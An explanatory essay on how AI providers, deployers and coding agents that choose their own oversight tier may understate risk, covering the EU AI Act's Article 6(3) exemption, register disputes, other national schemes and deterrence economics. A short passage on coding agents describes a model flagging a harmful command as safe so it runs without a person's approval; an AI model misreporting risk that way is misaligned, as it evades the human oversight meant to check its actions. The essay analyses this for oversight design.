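# Strategic underreporting when AI deployers and AI agents assign their own oversight tier

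## What it means to choose one's own oversight tier

Many schemes for overseeing artificial intelligence sort systems, organisations or single actions into oversight tiers, which set how much scrutiny or how many duties apply. Under self-classification, the overseen party chooses its own tier. That party also bears the burdens of a high tier, so it has a reason to choose a low one. Understatement means placement in a lower tier than the facts warrant, whatever the cause. It is strategic when the party places itself low because it gains by doing so.

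The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, lists recruitment among the areas where AI systems count as high-risk. But an exemption in Article 6(3) lets a software firm that sells a hiring tool in the EU declare that its tool is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The firm writes down its reasoning, registers the tool in an EU database and can then sell it without prior approval from any authority. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the firm must hand over its assessment if a national authority asks for it. Under the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027.

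In the other case, an AI agent makes the choice in seconds. Cline is a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* explains that the underlying model flags whether each command needs a person's approval. Running a project's tests is commonly marked safe and deleting files commonly requires approval, but the manual calls these "examples, not guarantees", and the flag isn't based on a fixed list. If the user has switched on automatic approval for safe commands and the model marks a harmful command as safe, the command runs without a prompt.

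### Why overseers use tiers and let the overseen choose

Tiers exist partly because attention is scarce. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify handing the review to an automated classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little consequence for them. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that an overseer who asks to review everything ends up checking very little. A tier that keeps routine cases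 away from the overseer leaves more attention for the rest.

The other reason for having a lower tier is the burden that oversight places on those subject to it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that only a limited set of uses within the sensitive areas counts as high-risk, which spares most systems in those areas an unnecessary burden. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. Lawmakers want a lower tier because of these costs, which are also what a firm saves by being placed in it.

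Overseers leave the choice of tier to the parties they oversee mostly because those parties know more. Under the AI Act, the tier depends on the system's intended purpose, which is defined by the firm that offers the system. The firm must also classify the system before launch, when there is no real use for an outsider to observe. An authority that wanted to classify the hiring tool on its own would first have to ask the firm what the tool is for.

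Outside review also costs money and needs competent reviewers. Yew and colleagues point out that the Act's preamble limits the scope of third-party assessment on the ground that certifiers do not yet have enough experience. Agent designers face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In OpenHands, a toolkit for building coding agents, the model can fill in a risk field while it writes each action, which saves a separate call to a second model. These are sensible reasons for self-classification, but the knowledge gap that makes it easier than outside review also makes a wrong classification hard to spot.

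### Who classifies, and against what kind of line

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system in its own work. The software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Article 6(3) lets the provider decide whether the exemption applies. The European Commission notes that once the provider applies it, the high-risk duties no longer apply to deployers either. The employer may therefore use a system whose risk the provider has understated, without having classified anything itself. The Commission encourages but does not require deployers to look up the exemption in the EU database before they buy.

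Some tiers depend on a number. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can serve many different tasks, carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Training compute is the running variable here, the measured quantity that determines the tier. Other fields of regulation use staff numbers and turnover in the same way. The threshold is a notch, a point at which total cost or duty jumps. A model just above it may have used only a percent or two more compute than one just below, but its provider must notify the Commission and meet extra documentation and cybersecurity requirements.

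Other tiers depend on a judgement, and the hiring tool falls under one of these. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and lists four kinds of task that qualify, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. In the European Commission's recruitment examples, tools that organise CVs in a searchable internal database or schedule interviews are exempt. A tool that scores or ranks candidates is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. A few fixed rules limit the judgement. For example, a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects of them by automated processing of their data, can never use the exemption.

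The difference between numerical and qualitative criteria matters for evidence as much as for law. When a number determines the tier, two people with the same records should reach the same tier, and a researcher can check for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold. "Materially influencing" has no numerical scale, so checking for bunching can't reveal a false or strained answer, and someone has to examine the system itself.

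Agents' risk labels combine a mechanical cut-off with the model's own judgement. By default, OpenHands requires a person to confirm any action labelled high or unknown risk, and lets actions with lower labels through. The model assigns these labels without relying on any measured quantity.

### Four routes to a lower tier

Suppose the hiring tool reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows recruiters a ranked list. It is high-risk according to the Commission's examples, but the firm can still end up in the lower tier in four different ways.

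The firm can change the product. If it removes the scoring and ranking before launch and sells a tool that only files CVs for recruiters to search, it has made a real response, meaning an actual change in size, design or use that moves a party into a lower tier. The firm may have done this only to save money, but applicants no longer face a machine ranking, which is the outcome the rule was meant to achieve. The change therefore need not count as gaming, and it involves no understatement.

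Real responses are harder to judge when a number is only a proxy for risk. A developer that trains with slightly less compute has really changed its model, but the model may be just as dangerous. Yew and colleagues report wide criticism of the 10²⁵ threshold as a haphazard proxy.

Or the firm can keep the scoring and look for an arrangement or description of the tool that fits the words of the exemption. This is avoision, conduct that keeps to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, in the space between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew and colleagues apply three tests before they include a type of conduct: it complies with the letter of the AI Act, it runs against the Act's intent in some way, and it makes economic sense compared with full compliance. They then sort avoision by the part of the law it exploits:

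- Scope: the party arranges its affairs so that the law does not apply at all. Their historical parallel comes from EU rules on genetically modified crops, after which seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain similar plants outside the definition.
- Exemptions: the law applies in general, but the party fits itself into a carve-out, such as the ones for scientific research and open-source software. Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption is the older example.
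- Categories: the party accepts the law and aims for a less demanding category of technology, risk or role. Chrysler designed a 2001 passenger vehicle to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

An exempted hiring tool that still ranks people would fit best in the last group, because the firm is still subject to the Act and avoids only the heavier duties.

The taxonomy describes what firms could do but does not estimate how often they do it. Yew and colleagues say that little avoision of the AI Act had been documented when they wrote, so they rely on precedents from other fields and countries. They also concede that courts may close some of these paths and that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) goes further and argues that such adaptation is the normal response to any system of risk categories, but it offers no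 data. The law firm McCann FitzGerald comes closer to observation in its *Employment Spotlight*, which remarks that many organisations have looked to Article 6(3) as a way out of high-risk classification. This shows demand for the exemption but not abuse, since a firm with a modest filing tool should be considering it too.

The boundary of avoision also moves. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot reach the lower tier simply by adding a requirement for human involvement, and authorities should assess a system split into several parts as a whole. If the final guidelines keep these readings and courts accept them, an arrangement that looked arguable in 2025 becomes an ordinary wrong classification. Anyone counting understatement therefore needs to say whether the letter of the rule or its purpose determines the correct tier. A count based strictly on the letter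 excludes successful avoision.

A firm misreports when its assessment states false facts, such as that a tool only files applicants' CVs when it also ranks them. The European Commission notes that market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can penalize providers that misclassify a system to escape the high-risk rules.

The last route involves no intent to gain. The firm may reason that a ranked list must be preparatory because recruiters take every final decision. This is an honest misclassification, meaning a wrong tier chosen through misunderstanding, and it is easy to make. Even the European Commission makes a mistake in its CV database example, describing the task as narrow and procedural but citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

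Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) observed this kind of confusion in *Self-Service or Not?*, in which 78 employees of one large company classified AI systems with a web questionnaire based on the Act. Unclear terms such as "safety component" caused difficulty, and 21 of the 67 people who worked unobserved reported trouble with particular questions. Several participants in the observed sessions answered the questions on prohibited practices with hypothetical misuse in mind instead of the intended use. That mistake would put a system in too high a tier, so honest errors can raise or lower the tier, while strategic ones lower it. The study did not measure how many final classifications were wrong.

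A coding agent has similar options. It may replace a deletion with a command that only lists files, which changes what it actually does, or it may flag the deletion incorrectly. In the second case, intent is far harder to establish than it is for a firm, because a "safe" flag looks the same whether the model misjudged the command or its training had favoured labels that avoid interruptions.

### The quantity to estimate

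The evidence needs to show what share of those who belong in the higher tier end up in the lower one, and by which route. Other figures are easily mistaken for this share, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hiring tools rank applicants when a new rule is introduced. Providers remove the ranking from 20 of them. Of the 80 that still rank people, providers put 50 in the higher tier and 30 in the lower.

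The rate of understatement is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. An observer who expected 100 high-risk entries and finds 50 might conclude that half were understated, but the 50 missing entries include the 20 real responses. An auditor who draws a random sample from the lower tier would find about 3% of it misclassified, because 30 of the 950 tools now in that tier do not belong there. Both have counted correctly, but neither can calculate the rate of understatement without knowing how many tools truly belong in the higher tier, and nobody records that number under self-classification.

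What an overseer could do about those 30 tools depends on the route each one took. Clearer guidance helps providers who misread the rule, but preventing false statements requires inspections and penalties. None of these measures stops avoision, which continues until someone rewrites the rule or a court reads it more broadly.

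## AI rules that leave the classification to the provider or deployer

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, can use the Article 6(3) exemption.

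Makers of product-related systems also have some choice in classification. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ties the term "safety component" to the purpose the provider gives the component. The term excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control. But a system whose failure would endanger health or safety is a safety component whatever the provider calls it.

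### The exemption and its limits

In the text of Article 6 that the European Commission publishes, a system qualifies for the exemption if it meets any one of four conditions. The provider must intend the system to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job advertisement;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
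- perform a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

All of these conditions depend on what the provider intends. The bar on profiling depends instead on whether the system "performs profiling of natural persons", which makes it the hardest part of Article 6(3) to avoid by rewording a product description. A firm can argue that its ranked list is only preparatory, but the bar still applies if the software evaluates each applicant's personal data to produce the ranking. An inspector can test this by running the software, without having to work out what the firm intended.

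The Commission may add to or modify the conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if equally strong evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. A good estimate of how often providers misuse a condition, if one could be produced, could therefore serve as evidence for deleting it.

### The written assessment and the register entry

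Member states asked whether the Commission could set a binding template for the written assessment that a provider must keep when it relies on the exemption. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a January presentation to national delegations, officials answered that the Act gives them no power to do so and that they saw no need. They promised non-binding guidance on what the assessment should cover.

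Article 49(2) then requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database. The current form, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, has seven fields:

- the provider's name and contact details;
- the details of anyone who files on the provider's behalf;
- the details of its authorised representative, if it has one;
- the system's trade name;
- a description of its intended purpose;
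- the condition or conditions in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies;
- whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled.

A provider that accepts the high-risk label fills in a longer form than one that claims the exemption. It must describe, among other things, the data the system uses and its operating logic, and in most areas it must upload the instructions for use. For a hiring tool, these documents are the most likely to show that the software scores people. A provider that claims the exemption does not have to submit them, so the public has less information about the systems whose classification is most open to doubt.

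Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the database. For other systems, the public can see that a firm has exempted its tool and under which condition, but cannot demand the assessment. A national equality body can get the assessment, but only by asking the market surveillance authority, which must then pass it on or obtain it from the provider.

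### How an authority can overrule the provider

Article 80 of the Act requires an authority to evaluate a self-exempted system once it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 80*). If the evaluation confirms this, the authority orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a set deadline. If the system is in use beyond the authority's own country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.

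The provider is fined if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. A firm that misread the rule and corrects its mistake in time gets an order but no fine under Article 80. This is fair to honest providers, but it also gives dishonest ones a reason to keep a plausible misreading on file, because the authority has to prove purpose as well as error. The procedure mostly fails to catch avoision, unless the authority reads the conditions more strictly than the provider did.

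Article 99 sets no separate maximum fine for a wrong classification. The maximum for breaching a provider's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies, and the European Parliament and Council extended that rule to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. A hiring-software firm with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000. Member states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

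Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This covers a false written assessment if the authority has asked for the document. Providers file register entries without being asked, so an authority would probably have to treat a false entry as some other breach.

National authorities supervise most providers, but the July amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office may inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It can also fine companies for infringements that Article 99(4) does not list, which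 closes some of the gaps that national authorities may face.

### The dispute over the register

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to end the registration requirement for self-exempted systems. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called registration a "disproportionate compliance burden", arguing that such systems pose no significant risk. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and hand it over on request. At the January session, the Commission added that the conditions for the exemption would stay the same and that only a procedural step would disappear. Providers of exempt systems would also no longer risk liability for failing to register.

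The main argument assumes that self-exempted systems are low-risk, which the register is supposed to help check. A self-exempted system is low-risk only if its provider classified it correctly, and the Commission was proposing to remove the public record of the providers who had made that judgement. The point about liability is true but adds little, because abolishing any duty removes the risk of breaching it.

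Sixty civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals, including the digital rights network EDRi, objected in a joint letter to EU lawmakers. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) sets out their case. They argued that without registration, regulators would find it harder to identify risky systems, and the Act could become a form of self-regulation. They also argued that the benefit was tiny, citing the Commission's own estimate that a company would save about €100.

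Both sides agreed that authorities could still request the written assessment, but they disagreed about whether that power would be much use on its own. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper of nine organisations, points out that authorities would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves. Without a list of exemptions, an authority can still learn of an unregistered system through a complaint, a news story or its own market research, but it can't draw a random sample to estimate how many exemptions are wrong. The critics had the better argument on this point, and the small saving further weakened the Commission's case.

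Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that kept registration. In the preamble to the final Regulation, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To reduce paperwork, as the Commission wanted, they deleted two fields from the form, points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B. In the old wording, preserved in Statewatch's *Annex II*, point 7 was for a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 was for the member states where the provider had made it available.

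EDRi slightly overstates the effect of the first deletion when it says the public entry would lose the reasons for the self-exemption, since the provider must still name the condition it relies on. But naming a condition such as "preparatory task" doesn't explain why the provider thought its tool met it, as the deleted summary would have. A researcher could have compared that explanation with the provider's advertising. An authority loses less, because it can ask for the full assessment.

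Without the country field, a regulator in Portugal can no longer use the form to identify the exempted systems on the Portuguese market, and has to find out by other means where each provider sells. If the whole registration costs a company about €100, leaving out two short answers saves it only part of that.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, but the starting date for registration is less clear. The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. They set no new date for Section 5, which contains the registration duty, so on paper that duty still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

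Article 6(3), however, is in Section 1 and does not apply until December 2027. The registration duty arises once a provider has concluded that its system is exempt under Article 6(3), so the most natural reading is that the duty cannot arise before then. In June 2026, Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, also described registration as part of the postponement, but it was summarising the political deal before the final text appeared. The reclassification procedure in Article 80 raises the same problem, because it also formally applies from August 2026 but depends on the conditions in Article 6(3).

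The postponement creates another way to avoid the high-risk duties without an exemption. The Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Regulation's preamble, the provider only needs to have lawfully supplied one unit by then. It can then supply more units of the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

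A firm could therefore launch its ranking tool in November 2027, openly accept that it is high-risk, and keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. EDRi warns that this exemption gives providers a reason to hurry products onto the market. Its effect depends on what authorities count as a significant design change, because most software changes often. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption will reduce the number of high-risk registrations even if no provider understates its system's risk.

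### What the draft guidelines would change

Because the tier depends on intended purpose, a provider might hope to determine its tier by how it describes that purpose. The European Commission addresses this in the general principles of its draft guidelines of May 2026. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, which authorities should read together.

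A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. Suppose the hiring firm's contract forbids customers to rank candidates, but the demonstration on its website ends with a ranked shortlist. Under the draft, the tool is high-risk. Any limit on use has to be concrete and appear consistently in all the materials.

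The same principle applies to general-purpose assistants. If a provider presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, then under the draft those uses count as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This gives the provider a strong incentive to write careful exclusions, which may change how customers use the assistant or only who is responsible for that use.

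An employer that uses such an assistant to rank applicants has changed the assistant's intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, the employer can then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The company that built the assistant would normally have to cooperate and share documentation, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The employer then becomes responsible for the classification, though it may not know about Article 25 and has no access to the technical files.

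Employers that build their own tools also decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. The amended AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. A company that develops a CV ranker and runs it in its own personnel department under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer.

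A firm might also try to avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. It could sell one module that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that sorts the results, and claim that each performs a narrow procedural task. The draft's instruction to assess a split system as a whole would defeat that claim if the modules together rank applicants. The instruction would be harder to apply if separate companies sold the modules and an employer combined them, because no single company would have sold the whole ranking system.

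The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter in practice, because Article 80 requires authorities to base their evaluations on them as well as on Article 6(3). The Act required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not come out until 19 May, and the Commission's page for them has only drafts. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final text by the end of 2026. Until then, a provider that follows the draft is relying on interpretations that may change.

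### Scores, determinations and rubrics elsewhere

Canada's federal government uses a score instead of an open-ended judgement. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to fully or partly automate an administrative decision completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of roughly a hundred questions. Its score on the risk questions, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies, with cut-offs at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision. The department publishes the result.

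If a department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A project at 55% would drop from level III to level II. This rewards departments for taking precautions, but promised precautions can also lighten a department's duties, and the department itself reports whether it has taken them. Because the cut-offs are known, an outsider can at least look for scores bunched just below them.

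American federal agencies classify their own AI systems under a test closer to the European one. A memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 of April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses qualify, but an agency can determine that a particular system does not. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact and continue to monitor them. An agency must stop using a system that falls short of these requirements unless the agency itself grants a waiver. Agencies also list their AI uses in public inventories. An agency could argue that a system's output is not a "principal basis" for a decision because a human official makes the real decision, and the same argument is available under the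 AI Act's phrase "materially influencing".

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves private deployers to decide whether their tools are covered. An employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary hiring or promotion decisions must obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules limit these requirements to tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides human conclusions. An employer that decides its tool has less influence doesn't have to file or publish anything. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged its tool to be out of scope or is ignoring the law. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

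*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a rubric that organisations can adopt for the AI agents they build in-house. Users of the rubric score each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, data sensitivity, memory and the reversibility of its actions. An agent goes in the high tier if it scores a 3 on any dimension or operates at the most autonomous of five levels, where people can only watch. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

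The rule prevents a user from hiding one serious risk behind eleven mild ones. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, which they say helps to separate the low tier from the medium one, but under their rules it never does. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension is low-risk, and a single 2 makes it medium-risk whatever the average is.

A single 3 places an agent in the high tier, where the recommended controls include validation by a third party. Long-term memory and access to third-party systems each score a 3, so honest answers would put many useful agents in that tier. A team whose agent has only one 3 can avoid the high tier by changing one answer, for instance by calling the agent's actions "partially reversible" instead of irreversible, and would then also avoid the outside validation that might have exposed the false answer. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the rubric on an illustrative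 example, which cannot show how teams score agents when a higher tier would delay their own project.

| Scheme | Who classifies | What decides the tier | Who sees the result | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Provider | Intended purpose and influence on decisions; profiling rules out the exemption | Public sees a short register entry for most systems; authorities can request the assessment | Order to comply; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for deliberate circumvention or failure to correct |
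| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal department | Questionnaire score, with a deduction for safeguards | Public | No fine; internal government measures |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | Whether the output is a principal basis for a consequential decision | Budget office and, through inventories, the public | No fine; agency must stop using a non-compliant high-impact system unless it grants a waiver |
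| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or employment agency | Weight of the tool's output in hiring or promotion | Nobody outside, if the employer decides that the law does not apply | Up to $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones |
| TrustX ARC | Organisation that builds the agent | Highest of twelve scores, plus autonomy level | The organisation itself | No legal penalty |

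## The theory of when understating pays

A fine deters understatement only if a firm thinks it likely enough to outweigh the saving. Suppose the hiring tool ranks applicants and therefore belongs in the high tier. By placing it in the lower tier, the firm saves an amount S, the cost of the high-tier duties. With probability p the authority finds out, and the firm pays a penalty F. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares about the average outcome and not about the spread around it, understates if

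S > pF

With an illustrative penalty of €500,000, a firm that saves €40,000 by understating its tier loses money on average if the chance of detection is above 8%. If understating saves €400,000, the chance has to exceed 80%, so the authority would need to examine more than four in every five low-tier claims to deter it.

This version assumes that the firm keeps its saving after the authority finds out. Under the AI Act, the authority also orders the firm to comply. If the firm then had to spend everything it had saved, it would understate only if S > p(S + F), and the thresholds would fall to about 7.4% and 44%. The real thresholds lie between these and the earlier ones, because a firm can't go back and monitor last year's hiring decisions. In this model, an order without a fine doesn't deter understating, since the firm would pay no more than if it had been honest from the start.

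### What the high tier costs

Published estimates of S differ by a factor of about 75. The lowest, about €8,000, comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) and covers only the duties to document a system and provide information about it. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) cites a fuller estimate, attributed to the Commission, of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules.

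The €400,000 that Yew and colleagues cite comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to that much for one high-risk system. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) disputes this. It was published by CEPS, the Brussels research institute that had led the cost study behind the figure. CEPS believes the Center simply added two of the study's numbers together, €330,000 for setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) and €71,400 for a year's upkeep. The €330,000 was the top of a range starting at €193,000.

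A firm bears the full set-up cost only if it has no such system, and its later products cost less to bring into compliance. Similarly, according to CEPS, the estimate that compliance adds 17% to development costs applies in full only to a firm that meets none of the Act's requirements in its normal work.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) gives both sides of the dispute. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, said that his figure took the quality management system into account. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". The Commission's position fits a maker of medical devices, which has had quality procedures for years, while Mueller's fits a ten-person start-up selling a CV ranker, which may have none.

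The highest figures come from industry. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a lobbying letter to EU lawmakers, puts the initial cost for a smaller firm at up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. It also gives an initial cost of €600,000, based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, reported by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) in *European AI Standards*. That total includes more than €200,000 for external certification, about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and 10–20% of managers' time. Only some high-risk systems need external certification, and hiring tools normally do not, so €600,000 is too high for the firm in the example. Companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to report high costs.

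| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost | Detection chance needed if the penalty is €500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documentation and information duties only | About €8,000 | 1.6% |
| Mills, citing the Commission | One system, with quality management already in place | €23,850–€40,400 | 4.8–8.1% |
| CEPS | Setting up a new quality management system | €193,000–€330,000 | 39–66% |
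| DIGITALEUROPE | Initial costs for a smaller firm | Up to €319,000 | 64% |
| Center for Data Innovation | One high-risk system at a small business | Up to €400,000 | 80% |
| DIGITALEUROPE, citing Kilian and colleagues | Initial costs with certification and staff | €600,000 | Even certain detection is not enough |

The decision depends on the extra cost of the high tier for this firm and this product. A company that already sells one high-risk system saves much less by understating the risk of the next one. For a small firm's first product, the saving could exceed the fine. The Center's hypothetical business would face a maximum fine of €300,000 under the Act's cap for smaller firms, so if it really saved €400,000, the fine alone could not deter it.

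Delays in harmonised standards, the detailed specifications that firms can follow to show that they comply, also raise S. The European Commission estimated from a survey of companies that costs would be 34% higher without these standards. That average appears to count the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises the estimate to roughly 57%.

### What the simple inequality leaves out

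A firm that is exposed can lose customers as well as pay a fine. If the hiring firm would lose another €500,000 in sales, the chance of detection needed to deter it halves, to 4% for the smaller saving and 40% for the larger. The threat of lost sales deters the firm only if customers would hear about the wrong classification and care about it.

Some buyers may prefer a supplier that accepts the high tier. Mills reports that procurement teams now consider compliance when choosing suppliers, and that contracts increasingly include compliance warranties, but gives no figures. If high-tier status brought in €30,000 of profit, the net saving from understating would fall from €40,000 to €10,000, and a 2% chance of detection would be enough to offset it. But an exemption frees the employer from its own high-risk duties, so a buyer that wants little paperwork has a reason to choose the exempted tool.

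People may also dislike lying. Unlike a fine, guilt doesn't depend on whether anyone checks. If signing a false assessment feels as bad to the firm's owner as losing €40,000, the owner won't do it to save €40,000, even with no inspections. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory of tax evasion, discusses preferences of this general kind to explain why some people never evade. It is unclear how far the idea applies to firms, because the employee who writes the assessment may feel the guilt while the owners keep the saving.

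Vague criteria weaken both restraints. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract, which leaves part of the risk assessment to the provider or deployer. A firm can defend a wrong answer as a reasonable reading, and its staff may come to believe the answer is right. Start-ups' risk classes are also hard for outsiders to check. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* found that missing details complicated human review.

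Suppose the authority can prove deliberate circumvention in only one of every four cases it detects. The expected fine on detection then falls from €500,000 to €125,000. Deterring the firm that saves €40,000 now requires a 32% chance of detection, and the fine cannot deter the firm that saves €400,000 even if detection is certain. An order to comply would still take away some of the saving, but this would only reduce the gain from understating, not eliminate it.

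These additions help explain the old puzzle of why many people comply even when pF looks small. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, in *The Tax Compliance Game*, cite an estimate that only 10–15% of taxable income in the United States went unreported. One reason is that many taxpayers would face a higher than average chance of an audit if they underreported. Employers send the tax agency a record of wages, and a computer flags any return that doesn't match, so a worker who hides wages is almost certain to face an audit.

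Other taxpayers may misjudge the odds. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) includes imperfect knowledge of the probability and size of sanctions among the extensions of the basic theory. Graetz and colleagues assume that some taxpayers are habitual compliers, who report truthfully whatever the odds.

AI providers may have similar motives. In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies broadly welcomed the AI Act for its common standards, level playing field and effect on public trust. But expressing support in an interview does not commit a company to anything, and no third party reports a system's intended purpose to the authority the way employers report wages. High tax compliance is therefore weak evidence that providers will classify their systems honestly.

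### Bigger fines and risky bets

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that crime can be a rational decision, in which a person weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates the best-known consequence of this argument. If an authority doubles the fine and halves its inspections, the expected fine, pF, stays the same, and so does deterrence, but enforcement costs less. The authority should therefore set the fine at the maximum and inspect rarely. For the hiring firm, a €1 million fine with a 4% chance of detection would deter as well as a €500,000 fine with an 8% chance.

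Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about the university's research on taxes, notes that the theory, if taken literally, implies that an efficient tax system would torture and hang cheats. Legislators limit penalties for legal and moral reasons. Once the fine reaches its limit, an overseer who wants to deter more underreporting has to raise the chance of detection or make the high tier less burdensome.

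Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, applied the economics of risky choices to taxpayers deciding how much income to hide. Their taxpayers are risk-averse, meaning they will give up some average gain to avoid a possible large loss. Suppose the hiring firm can save €40,000 by understating but faces a 7% chance of a €500,000 penalty. It gains €5,000 on average, but it has a 7% chance of ending up €460,000 worse off. Many small firms would refuse that bet, so the basic inequality overpredicts understatement among them. A start-up that will close anyway if it can't sell its tool has less to lose.

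Understating a tier also differs from understating income, because a taxpayer can hide a small part of their income, while the hiring firm either claims the exemption or doesn't. A department that fills in Canada's questionnaire is more like the taxpayer, since it can understate several answers slightly until its score drops below a cut-off.

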